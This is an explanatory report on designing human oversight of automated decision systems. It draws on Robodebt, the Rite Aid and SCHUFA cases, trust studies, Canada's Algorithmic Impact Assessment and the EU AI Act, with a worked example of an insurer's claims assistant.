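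The inquiry also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, AAP reports. If early reviewers have no power to stop a project, they may only produce another warning that gets ignored. The Royal Commission evidently saw this risk in legal work too, because it recommended that departments record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft.

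Almost three of Robodebt's four and a half years came after the public criticism of late 2016, so suspending the scheme then would still have spared many people, though not those who had already received notices. Robodebt is therefore a strong argument for giving someone the power to stop a system, whether they first use it before launch or a year later.

Robodebt is weaker evidence about reputation than it looks. The damage is obvious, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* opens with a passage in which the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". But nobody has compared Robodebt with a similar scheme that had early oversight, and schemes that avoid scandal rarely make the news. The government also didn't change course despite three years of bad publicity, so fear of embarrassment may be a poor substitute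 for a formal duty to act.

### The Rite Aid case

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The software alerted staff when a customer seemed to match an entry in a database of people the company believed had committed or attempted crimes in its shops. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid. The complaint covered 2012 to 2020 and alleged that employees had wrongly accused customers on the basis of thousands of false matches (Retail TouchPoints, *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*, 2023). Many of the database images were low quality, including some from employees' phones and news stories, according to Progressive Grocer's *Rite Aid banned using facial recognition part FTC settlement*.

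The FTC's announcement, *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), accuses the company of failures before and after launch. Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, and had not properly considered the risks to people it misidentified, which were higher for some groups. It had also failed to keep poor-quality images out of the database. After launch, the company did not regularly check the system's accuracy or track how often matches were false, and it did not adequately train the employees who acted on the alerts. The FTC said the system had falsely tagged women and people of colour in particular.

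Rite Aid employees received each alert and could have decided not to act on it. But with a blurry photograph, little training and no idea how often the system was wrong, they had almost no basis for disagreeing with it. The FTC's case was largely about the conditions that would have helped employees judge the alerts better, most of which depend on work a company can do before launch. Tracking false matches is an exception because it can only be done once the system is in real use, and the complaint treated Rite Aid's failure to do it as seriously as the lack of testing.

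Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the company must have comprehensive safeguards if it later uses automated systems that identify customers from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face). It must also stop using any such system whose risks it cannot control. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

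Rite Aid's history with the FTC made matters worse. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) explains that the FTC also alleged a breach of a 2010 order, in which the company had agreed to protect customers' personal information. The conduct in the complaint had ended three years before the case, so abandoning a system does not necessarily end the legal risk from it.

### SCHUFA and the lender who follows the score

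Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can get into legal difficulty under this article even if an employee formally approves each result.

The EU Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* identifies this finding as central to the reasoning.

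The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never objects, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. It has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent or national law permits the decision with suitable safeguards. The court sent the case back to German judges to consider whether a German exemption covered SCHUFA.

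Suppose an insurer buys fraud scores from another company, and its claims handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score. By the same reasoning, the supplier may be making the decision, however the insurer describes the process. Both companies then have a problem. Better paperwork won't solve it, because the insurer would have to show that its handlers weigh other evidence and sometimes reach a different answer.

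The handlers' rejection rate, the share of reviewed outputs that they refuse or correct, is one piece of evidence, but it is easy to misread. If the scores are right 99% of the time, excellent reviewers will reject only about 1% of them, but reviewers who reject cases at random might have the same rate. The ruling sets no minimum rate. A better defence would include records of what the handlers looked at and why they agreed. The insurer can have those records only if its software shows handlers more than the score and stores what they do with that information.

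### Does documented early oversight lead to lighter treatment?

European data protection law gives companies some reason to build in human oversight early. Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to take protective measures both when they decide how to process personal data and during the processing. Article 83 requires authorities to consider those measures when they set a fine. A company that has a dated risk assessment, test results and a plan for human review from the design stage can therefore cite them in its favour.

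Neither case shows whether a company that built in oversight early would pay a smaller fine. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid lacked safeguards, so there was no early oversight to reward, and the SCHUFA ruling interpreted what counts as a decision and did not set a penalty. Direct evidence would be a decision in which an authority cited early oversight as a reason for reducing a fine or closing an inquiry. Even then, it might be unclear whether the early start mattered or only the fact that the safeguards worked. Based on these cases, the claim that early oversight eases scrutiny is an inference from the wording of the law.

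Early documents can also count against an organisation. If engineers warn in writing that the claims assistant underpays older customers and managers launch it anyway, an investigator will find proof that the company knew. Records are still worth keeping, because a company without them would struggle to show that it had taken any care, but the benefit comes from acting on the findings.

### What happens when people can adjust the answer

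Trust is the best studied of the claimed benefits. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment with 292 people, mostly students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants made 20 predictions of how well American high school students had done in a national mathematics test, given nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

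Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them, truthfully, that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected estimates so that the model's and the person's never differed by more than 2 percentiles. One group of 108 had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other 184 participants could adjust them first.

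Keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the results, but made the results slightly less accurate. People who could make adjustments chose the model 73% of the time, compared with 66% for those who could not. They rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41, but their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4.

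The participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they changed only 60% of the estimates with large errors (26 percentiles or more), compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller corrections to the large errors.

This result is less damning than it sounds because the task was an unusually hard test of oversight. A large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than the nine facts would suggest, and participants had no way to see that on the screen. A claims handler, by contrast, can compare a proposed payment with an invoice. The participants were also not experts and never found out how well they were doing. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentiles. Still, the experiment shows that people may welcome a chance to intervene even when they have no information that would help them use it, and Sele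 and Chugunova conclude that putting a human in the loop by default might not be desirable.

The gain in uptake is also limited to a choice between a model and another person's estimate. The experiment didn't measure whether participants would use AI instead of their own judgement. Participants also supervised the system themselves, whereas an insurer's customers have to trust a reviewer they will never meet.

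### Do reviewers come to trust the system?

Correcting an AI system can lower trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to check a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked each result as right or wrong. Telling people that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

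In two further experiments, a system identified the topic of a text, and participants adjusted its list of the most important words. These corrections did not reduce trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people feel they are shaping the system rather than fixing its mistakes. That may be right, but the tasks also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as using text instead of pictures.

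The system's accuracy never changed, but participants in every group thought it was getting worse in the photograph task and better in the text tasks. An insurer that asks its reviewers each month whether the claims assistant is improving could get a confident answer in either direction, so it needs to measure accuracy separately.

### What patients and the public respond to

Patients don't usually operate the AI that affects their care, which makes them a closer match for the insurer's customers. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight respects, and participants chose the device they would rather trust or accept. A statement that a healthcare provider had verified the results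 was one of four items that clearly raised the likelihood of trust, by between 14.1% and 19.3%. The others were regulatory approval, high accuracy and an explanation of what the AI added to normal care.

Some labels also described proactive auditing of the device and others reactive auditing, a difference close to the question of timing. This safety information had less influence on patients, who apparently cared more about whether a clinician had looked at their results than about whether the maker looked for faults or waited for them to appear. If customers behave the same way, starting oversight early will earn little trust by itself, even if it does a lot of good.

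Patients notice how a doctor uses AI, at least when someone describes it to them. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in an image of the retina. In others it also suggested a diagnosis, which in the first experiment lowered trust in the medical decision from 5.37 to 5.00 on a 7-point scale. In the second experiment, trust fell in the same way when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's suggestion together, but not when the doctor formed an independent view of the image first. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly, so the loss of trust may matter less in practice than it seems.

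In this case, what patients prefer also seems to produce better decisions. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice did more damage when participants saw it before making their own judgement than after. An insurer could apply this by having reviewers estimate a payment before they see the assistant's figure. Reviews would take longer, and the software would have to hide the figure until the reviewer had made an estimate, which is easier to build in while developers are still designing the screens.

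Not every study finds that human oversight improves how people see a system. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites earlier research that found people thought a process was fairer when they could contest its decisions, but found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This fits with Robodebt, whose victims needed a way to challenge a debt at least as much as an official to approve it. The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review wherever the government automates decisions.

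*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on the subject, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team conducted the research independently, with some funding from the consultancy KPMG. Of those surveyed, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a person could correct, override or challenge its output. This figure is less impressive when compared with those for the other items on the survey's list.

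| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organisation trains employees in safe use | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
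| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

People agreed with almost every safeguard in the survey, but agreeing was easy because the question didn't ask them to choose between safeguards or accept a slower service in return. Employees gave more informative answers when they had to choose a balance between humans and AI in management decisions such as hiring and pay. The most popular option, chosen by 45%, was three-quarters human and one-quarter AI. Only 14% wanted no AI, and 2% wanted no humans.

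### When more trust does harm

The same survey gives a reason to be careful about treating trust as a benefit in itself. Gillespie and colleagues modelled statistically what predicts whether employees engage critically with AI, for example by checking its output before they use it. Knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.41 (a larger number means a stronger link). Trust had a coefficient of −0.24, so people who trusted AI more tended to check it less. Two-thirds of employees who use AI at work admitted to having relied on its output without evaluating it.

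Trust was also only weakly associated with how often employees used AI (0.05). Governance practices such as monitoring and clear accountability were associated with slightly less use (−0.09) and somewhat more critical engagement (0.11). These survey correlations can't prove cause, but they don't support the idea that oversight builds trust and trust then drives adoption. If anything, governance seems to make people a little slower to use AI and more careful when they do.

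Some arithmetic with the insurer shows how trust can turn a weak safeguard into a harmful one. Suppose its assistant gets 5% of 50,000 claims wrong, or 2,500 a year, always to the claimant's disadvantage. With no review, wary claimants check their own payments and notice 30% of the errors. The insurer then announces that a person reviews every claim. Claimants relax, and now notice only 10% of the errors that reach them. (These figures are invented.)

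| Arrangement | Errors that reach claimants | Share claimants notice | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,500 | 30% | 1,750 |
| Reviewers catch 10% of errors | 2,250 | 10% | 2,025 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 500 | 10% | 450 |

Good reviewers cut the number of undetected errors by about three-quarters. Poor reviewers leave more undetected errors than no reviewers at all, because the announcement has made claimants less careful and the reviewers haven't made up for it. In general, if reviewers catch a share c of the errors, and claimants notice a share k₀ of the errors without review but only k₁ after the announcement, then review reduces undetected errors only when

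(1 − c) × (1 − k₁) < 1 − k₀.

With the insurer's figures, c has to be greater than about 22%. An insurer that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch doesn't know whether its c is that high. Its customers can't know either, because they have only the announcement to go by.

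## Planning oversight before the system is built

An organisation can settle much of its human oversight before anyone writes code or signs a contract with a supplier. The work takes seven steps:

1. State what the system is for and what it is not for.
2. List the people it could harm.
3. Set a risk tier, a level of risk that determines how much oversight the system gets.
4. Name a person who owns the outcome.
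5. Decide which decisions people will keep.
6. Budget for review.
7. Write down what would stop the project.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can budget for review before knowing which outputs a person has to see. Each step also produces a document, which people can fill in without deciding anything.

Suppose the insurer wants to extend its claims assistant from simple claims to most of its household and motor business. The larger assistant would make 10,000 recommendations a day, each to pay, reduce or refuse a claim, and would save 4 minutes of a handler's time on each. (These figures are also invented.)

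### The use, its limits and the people at risk

A useful statement of purpose says what task the system does, which cases it handles and what happens to its output. The insurer might write that the assistant recommends what to do with household and motor claims under 5,000 euros but does not handle injuries, suspected fraud or complaints. A narrower use is easier to check but saves less time.

The insurer also has to say whether a recommendation takes effect automatically or goes to a handler. An output can do harm even if it is called a recommendation. Canada's rules on automated decisions in the federal government apply even if a system only gives an officer a score, a summary or a suggested answer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

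The planning stage is also the time to ask whether the organisation should use AI at all. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) advises departments to make sure AI is the right tool, and not to invest until they have the capacity to understand, develop and maintain the project.

A statement like "Improves the efficiency of claims handling" is useless for oversight because it rules nothing out. The insurer can test its own statement by giving two handlers the same 20 old claims and asking each separately which ones the assistant may handle. If their answers differ, a reviewer won't be able to apply the limits either.

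The list of people at risk should go beyond the typical customer. A wrongly refused claim does more harm to a family with no savings, and the assistant may be more likely to misread a claimant who writes poor German. Reviewers could also take the blame for errors they had no time to find. The insurer can write the list at headquarters or ask handlers and consumer groups to help. Asking for help takes longer but will probably reveal harms that managers have never seen. If the list names only "customers" and "reputational risk", or gives "human review" as the remedy for every harm, its writers haven't thought about it much.

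### Setting a risk tier

The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, advises that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose a scheme based on the same principle, with a human on the loop for low-risk systems and a human in the loop for medium- and high-risk ones. In especially sensitive settings, they add a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system. They illustrate the scheme with examples such as bank loans and patient scheduling, but the examples don't show that it prevents harm.

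An organisation can set one tier for a whole system or a separate tier for each kind of decision. The insurer's assistant might recommend paying an 80-euro windscreen claim and refusing a fire damage claim. With a single tier, the insurer would review the windscreen claim too much or the fire claim too little. BCG suggests varying review by the system's purpose or, more finely, by the specific decision. The AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends setting oversight separately for each system, even when two systems are technically similar, and recording it in the design or procurement documents.

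A tier has become paperwork if nothing changes when it goes up. Canada's system avoids this by attaching specific duties to each level.

### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for automated systems that make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, whose 65 risk questions add points for features that make a project more dangerous. Anyone may reuse the questionnaire under an open licence.

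| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. The department deducts 15% from a project's risk score only if the project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (76% or more).

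If the insurer borrows the tool and its assistant has a risk score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, the assistant is in Level III. If the insurer also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the assistant drops to Level II, but with 61 points it would stay in Level III.

Adding up points can hide a severe harm. A project that scored the combined maximum of 60 points for impact and decision, but nothing in the other areas, would reach only 36%, or Level II. An organisation that copies this scoring could fix the problem with a rule that any serious and irreversible harm puts a system in the top tiers, whatever its total.

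Second, departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the insurer can't yet answer five questions about its data worth 4 points each, its score could fall from 90 to 70, which is Level II without any mitigation. Since people know least at the start, an organisation using the tool for early planning would do better to assume the highest-risk answer until it knows the real one.

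### What each level requires of people

The impact level determines how much people must take part in decisions. The table combines the current score ranges with the rules on human involvement and approval in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
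| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | The same as Level I | No special approval |
| III, high impact | 51–75% | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | The same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

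The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, among other things, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for departments to make existing systems comply.

The consultation draft for that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision only from Level III up. It added that people should be able to override the system at every level and should help with quality assurance at Levels I and II. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the 2023 text, also describes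 a human final decision as required at the two highest levels.

A single mitigation point could therefore determine whether people have to decide all 10,000 of the insurer's daily claims or none of them. Any scoring system with thresholds has this problem, and it gives project teams a reason to adjust their answers. Readers of the assessment should be suspicious of a score just below a threshold.

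A consequential project could score low on older versions of the tool. In an assessment published by the Government of Canada, a proposed pilot to automate the evaluation of job candidates had a risk score of 33, which the deduction reduced to 28. This put the pilot in Level I, so the directive did not require a person to take part directly in decisions. The department might still have chosen to involve one, since it did not plan to change the roles of its human resources staff.

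### When departments complete and update the assessment

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what they built. They publish the second version. They must consult their lawyers earlier, from the concept stage. A legal check at that stage could have stopped Robodebt.

A pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. After launch, departments review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, handle many cases or operate in a fast-changing environment.

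The Government of Canada says a new assessment is needed for changes such as better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients or use in another service, but not for security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works. People could disagree about whether one is needed when a supplier replaces a model and describes the change as routine. The insurer would be wise to treat a new model as a new system until tests show otherwise.

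The assessment can easily become paperwork. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had about 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes to complete. Someone who finishes today's 106 questions that quickly has probably not consulted a lawyer or a front-line officer. A witness who worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that people wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

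Publishing information about an AI system doesn't necessarily show whether people really oversee it. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register of AI systems that Canada released in November 2025. They found that the register describes the technology but obscures the human discretion and training needed to operate it, and they warn that such registers could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". The government assembled this first version from existing documents, including impact assessments, so when an entry doesn't mention training, readers can't tell whether the department failed to train its staff or the documents just left it out.

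### An owner, and the decisions people keep

In Canada, responsibility for the assessment rests with the senior official in charge of the programme that uses the system, normally an assistant deputy minister. This is sensible because that official also controls the programme's staff and targets. The insurer could give this responsibility to its head of claims, its head of technology or a committee. The head of claims can assign more reviewers or send the work back to handlers, while the head of technology usually can't do either. A committee brings in more expertise, but each member can easily assume that someone else is watching.

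The system's owner needs the power to stop it and the money to pay for more review. Before approving the project, the insurer can ask the head of claims what they would do if the assistant began refusing valid claims. If they would have to ask another department for permission to act, the insurer has named the wrong person or given that person too little power.

The owner then chooses which decisions people will make. In Canada, people must make every final decision at Levels III and IV. At lower levels, an organisation can choose by type of decision, and good candidates are those that are hard to reverse or depend on facts the system doesn't have. The insurer might have staff decide refusals, large reductions and claims from people it knows to be in financial difficulty. Suppose these make up the riskiest tenth of its claims, or 1,000 a day.

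The insurer could also let the assistant choose which claims a person reviews. BCG suggests building systems that rate their own confidence, with more human review when confidence is low. This helps when the assistant is unsure about a claim, but not when it is confident and wrong. A fixed rule, such as sending every refusal to a person, applies however confident the assistant is. The insurer could use both methods.

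This step has become paperwork if reviewers have time only to agree.

### The review budget

The assistant's 10,000 recommendations save handlers about 667 hours a day. Reviewing all of them at 3 minutes each would take 500 hours and leave a quarter of the saving. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take 50 hours. A reviewer has perhaps six productive hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, so the insurer would need nine reviewers for that tenth.

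| Plan | Review hours a day | Reviewers needed | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, 3 minutes each | 500 | 84 | 167 |
| Riskiest 10%, 3 minutes each | 50 | 9 | 617 |
| Riskiest 10%, 8 minutes each | 133 | 23 | 533 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the riskiest tenth of claims probably includes the longest files and the most disputed facts. Even if three minutes is the right average for all claims, an insurer that applies it to the riskiest tenth will hire nine people when it needs 23. Its timing test should therefore use claims from that group.

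The reviewers also have to be good at the work. BCG recommends that a skilled claims adjuster review the output of a system that processes insurance claims, so the insurer can't fill the posts with its cheapest staff. Nine reviewers must be at work each day, so the insurer might need to employ eleven to cover holidays and illness.

The budget should also cover days with unusually many claims. After a storm, the assistant might make 20,000 recommendations, 2,000 of them risky. Nine reviewers with 54 hours between them would then have about 1.6 minutes for each risky one. The insurer should decide in advance whether to let claims wait, bring in trained handlers from other teams or accept weaker checks, because otherwise reviewers will hurry.

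A review budget has no practical effect if it gives a number of hours but doesn't name the reviewers, or if the financial plan still counts the full 667 hours as savings.

### What the unreviewed 90% needs

With nine reviewers, 9,000 recommendations a day take effect unchecked. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, or 500 a day, and half of these are in the riskiest tenth. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see will stop 200. The other 300 reach claimants, and 250 of those come from claims that nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would stop only half of the errors.

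The insurer could get more protection by limiting what the assistant may do alone. It might let the assistant pay claims in full up to a certain amount, but send every refusal and reduction to a person. Errors in the unreviewed group would then mostly be overpayments, which cost the insurer money but rarely hurt the claimant. But if 15% of recommendations are to refuse or reduce a claim, reviewing them at 3 minutes each takes 75 hours a day, and the insurer needs 13 reviewers instead of nine.

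Claimants also need a way to reach a person. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while a decision is being made, whereas intervention is a review people can ask for after a significant decision made solely by automated means. That review must be able to change the result. In the EU, the insurer would first have to establish that the GDPR lets it automate such decisions.

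Reviews on request will miss people who don't realise they were underpaid, so the insurer also needs to check a random sample. Checking 200 of the 9,000 unreviewed claims daily, at 3 minutes each, would take 10 more hours a day and one more reviewer. About 2.8% of these claims are wrong, so after five days the sample would contain 1,000 claims and about 28 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. The insurer could also test its risk ranking by comparing this rate with the riskiest tenth of claims, where 25% of recommendations are wrong. If the two rates were similar, the insurer would be sending the wrong claims to its reviewers.

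Fewer than six errors a day turn up in the sample, so it is mainly useful for showing when something is wrong. The insurer needs the stored records to find and reopen similar claims. It also can't truthfully tell customers that a person reviews every claim.

### Writing down what would stop the project

People find it easier to agree on a limit before they have spent money and promised a launch date. The insurer can set its limits at the concept stage, each with a number or a clear test. It might stop the project if its lawyers find no lawful way to automate the unreviewed payments, or if the supplier won't let it store the documents behind each recommendation. It could also limit review time. If the business case requires the system to save 500 hours a day, the insurer has 167 hours for review, or 10 minutes for each of the 1,000 riskiest claims. If trials show that a proper check takes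 15 minutes, the project no longer meets its business case in that form.

A high score in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds duties but doesn't stop a project unless someone refuses approval. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials ignored serious questions about its legality, so each condition for stopping a project should also name the person who has to act on it. A promise to "stop if risks become unacceptable" doesn't say who must act or which risks are unacceptable. A numerical limit has no effect if the team raises it as soon as the project exceeds it, so any change should require the named person's signature and a written reason.

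### Bringing business, legal and front-line staff together

One team rarely knows enough to carry out all seven steps. With joint intake, people from the business, technical, legal and front-line sides examine a proposal together before it gets funding. In the insurer's case, managers bring the savings target, engineers explain what the system can record, lawyers say which decisions need a person, and claims handlers bring difficult past claims. Without joint intake, these people often see the project one after another, and the lawyers and claims handlers may not see it until the contract is signed.

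The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that, according to Canadian officials, impact assessments improve when legal and subject experts work on them with IT staff. IT departments often did the earlier assessments, and one official suggested that technical experts without a background in law or social impacts may be poorly equipped to do them. The officials' view deserves some weight because they had seen many assessments, but they were judging the quality of the documents, not how many people were harmed.

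In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analysed diaries by two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot at a software company, and interviewed eight AI experts. The first prototype drew its answers from the company's manuals, but these answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team redesigned the system around procedures written by people, and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and log questions the chatbot had failed to resolve.

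The team gathered requirements from stakeholders before it built the prototype, but front-line knowledge still came too late, or nobody had asked for it in a useful form. This suggests that joint intake should include testing a cheap prototype on real cases, because experienced staff may not think to mention where they depart from the manual until they see a wrong answer. The insurer would probably learn more from a few days of testing a prototype on 100 old claims with handlers than from another meeting.

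One chatbot and eight interviews can't show that joint intake saves money or prevents harm. The study has no comparison project, and the engineers were describing their own work. It does describe a case where a prototype exposed a mismatch while the team could still rebuild the system.

### Specialists and targets under deadline pressure

Some organisations might go further and put an oversight specialist inside the product team. The specialist hears about a design choice on the day the team makes it, while a central committee may hear about it a month later. But a specialist whose pay and promotion depend on the product manager will find it hard to delay a launch. The specialist could instead work with the team every day but report to someone outside it, with a direct line to the owner. This arrangement costs more, and an organisation with dozens of small projects would probably reserve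 it for the higher tiers.

Formal roles may also matter less than they seem to. Suksakul and colleagues found that people negotiated who had authority according to expertise, context and confidence in the system's output, often beyond their official roles. Delivery deadlines, staffing and computing budgets led teams to reduce the scope of projects and postpone improvements they considered non-critical. People checked outputs selectively because checking took so much time. A specialist who has been involved from the start can therefore still be overruled near the deadline, especially if the team has listed the review screen as a later improvement.

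Changing the target removes some of that pressure. If the insurer rewards the head of claims for the full 667 hours saved, every minute of review looks like a shortfall. The insurer could set the target at 617 hours and treat the 50 hours of review as part of the work. But if it still rewards savings beyond the target, cutting each review from 3 minutes to 1 would appear to save another 33 hours a day. The insurer would do better to set the review hours separately and give managers no credit for cutting them.

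## Designing the system and the reviewer's job together

Budgeting time for human review protects people only if reviewers can see the information they need and act on what they find. Both depend largely on the software, and developers make most of the relevant choices before any reviewer starts work. An organisation therefore has to design the system and the reviewer's job at the same time.

### What is hard to add later

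Logs are the clearest case, because they can't be created after the fact. If the insurer starts storing the documents behind its assistant's recommendations in June, it can't find out in July why the assistant refused a claim in March. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging from two European standards bodies, groups the events to record by purpose: investigating dangerous situations, identifying substantial changes to the system, and monitoring it in use. For the claims assistant, a useful log would hold each recommendation, the model version and documents behind it, and what the reviewer opened and decided. It shouldn't hold everything, because claim files contain personal data and a bigger archive does more damage if it leaks.

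Reviewers also need the evidence in front of them. A reviewer with three minutes per claim will often skip an invoice that takes a minute to open in another program. Putting the invoice beside the recommendation depends on the assistant as well as the screen, because the assistant has to record which page each figure came from.

Staff can easily reject a recommendation before it takes effect, but reversing it afterwards is often hard. If the assistant pays claims instantly, correcting an overpayment means asking the claimant for money back. If the insurer instead sends all payments at six in the evening, staff have time to cancel most mistakes, though claimants wait a few hours longer. A wrong refusal is harder to undo, because the claimant may already have borrowed money for the repair.

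A stop function needs a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm and the work can continue some other way. In the air traffic control example by Gaube and colleagues, controllers cannot pause an aircraft in flight, so they must be able to carry on without the AI. The insurer would have to send new claims to handlers, with burst pipes ahead of scratched bumpers. Stopping the whole assistant would give the handlers 667 extra hours of work a day, so any manager would hesitate to order it. A separate switch for each type of claim would let the head of claims stop refusals of motor claims, for example, and leave the rest running. Developers can add such switches easily only if they have kept the parts of the assistant separate.

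People also need enough time. If 9,000 unreviewed recommendations take effect over a ten-hour day, or 900 an hour, another 600 go through while staff spend 40 minutes finding someone with permission to stop the assistant. The time reviewers have to decide a single claim may depend on another department. If the marketing team has promised customers an answer within an hour, reviewers have less than an hour, however difficult the file.

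A reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system in the software's permissions as well as in the job description. A reviewer whose rejections need a manager's approval can only object. In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that the law requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. The article has no figures on how common this is, but it can easily happen by accident. For example, if approving takes one click and rejecting takes a ten-minute form, the reviewer who finds the most errors will have the longest queue.

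### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

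A provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having an experienced adjuster check every refusal. It can also do both. For high-risk systems, the law requires the provider to identify these measures before it puts the system on the market or into service, which partly settles when to start.

The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

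- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

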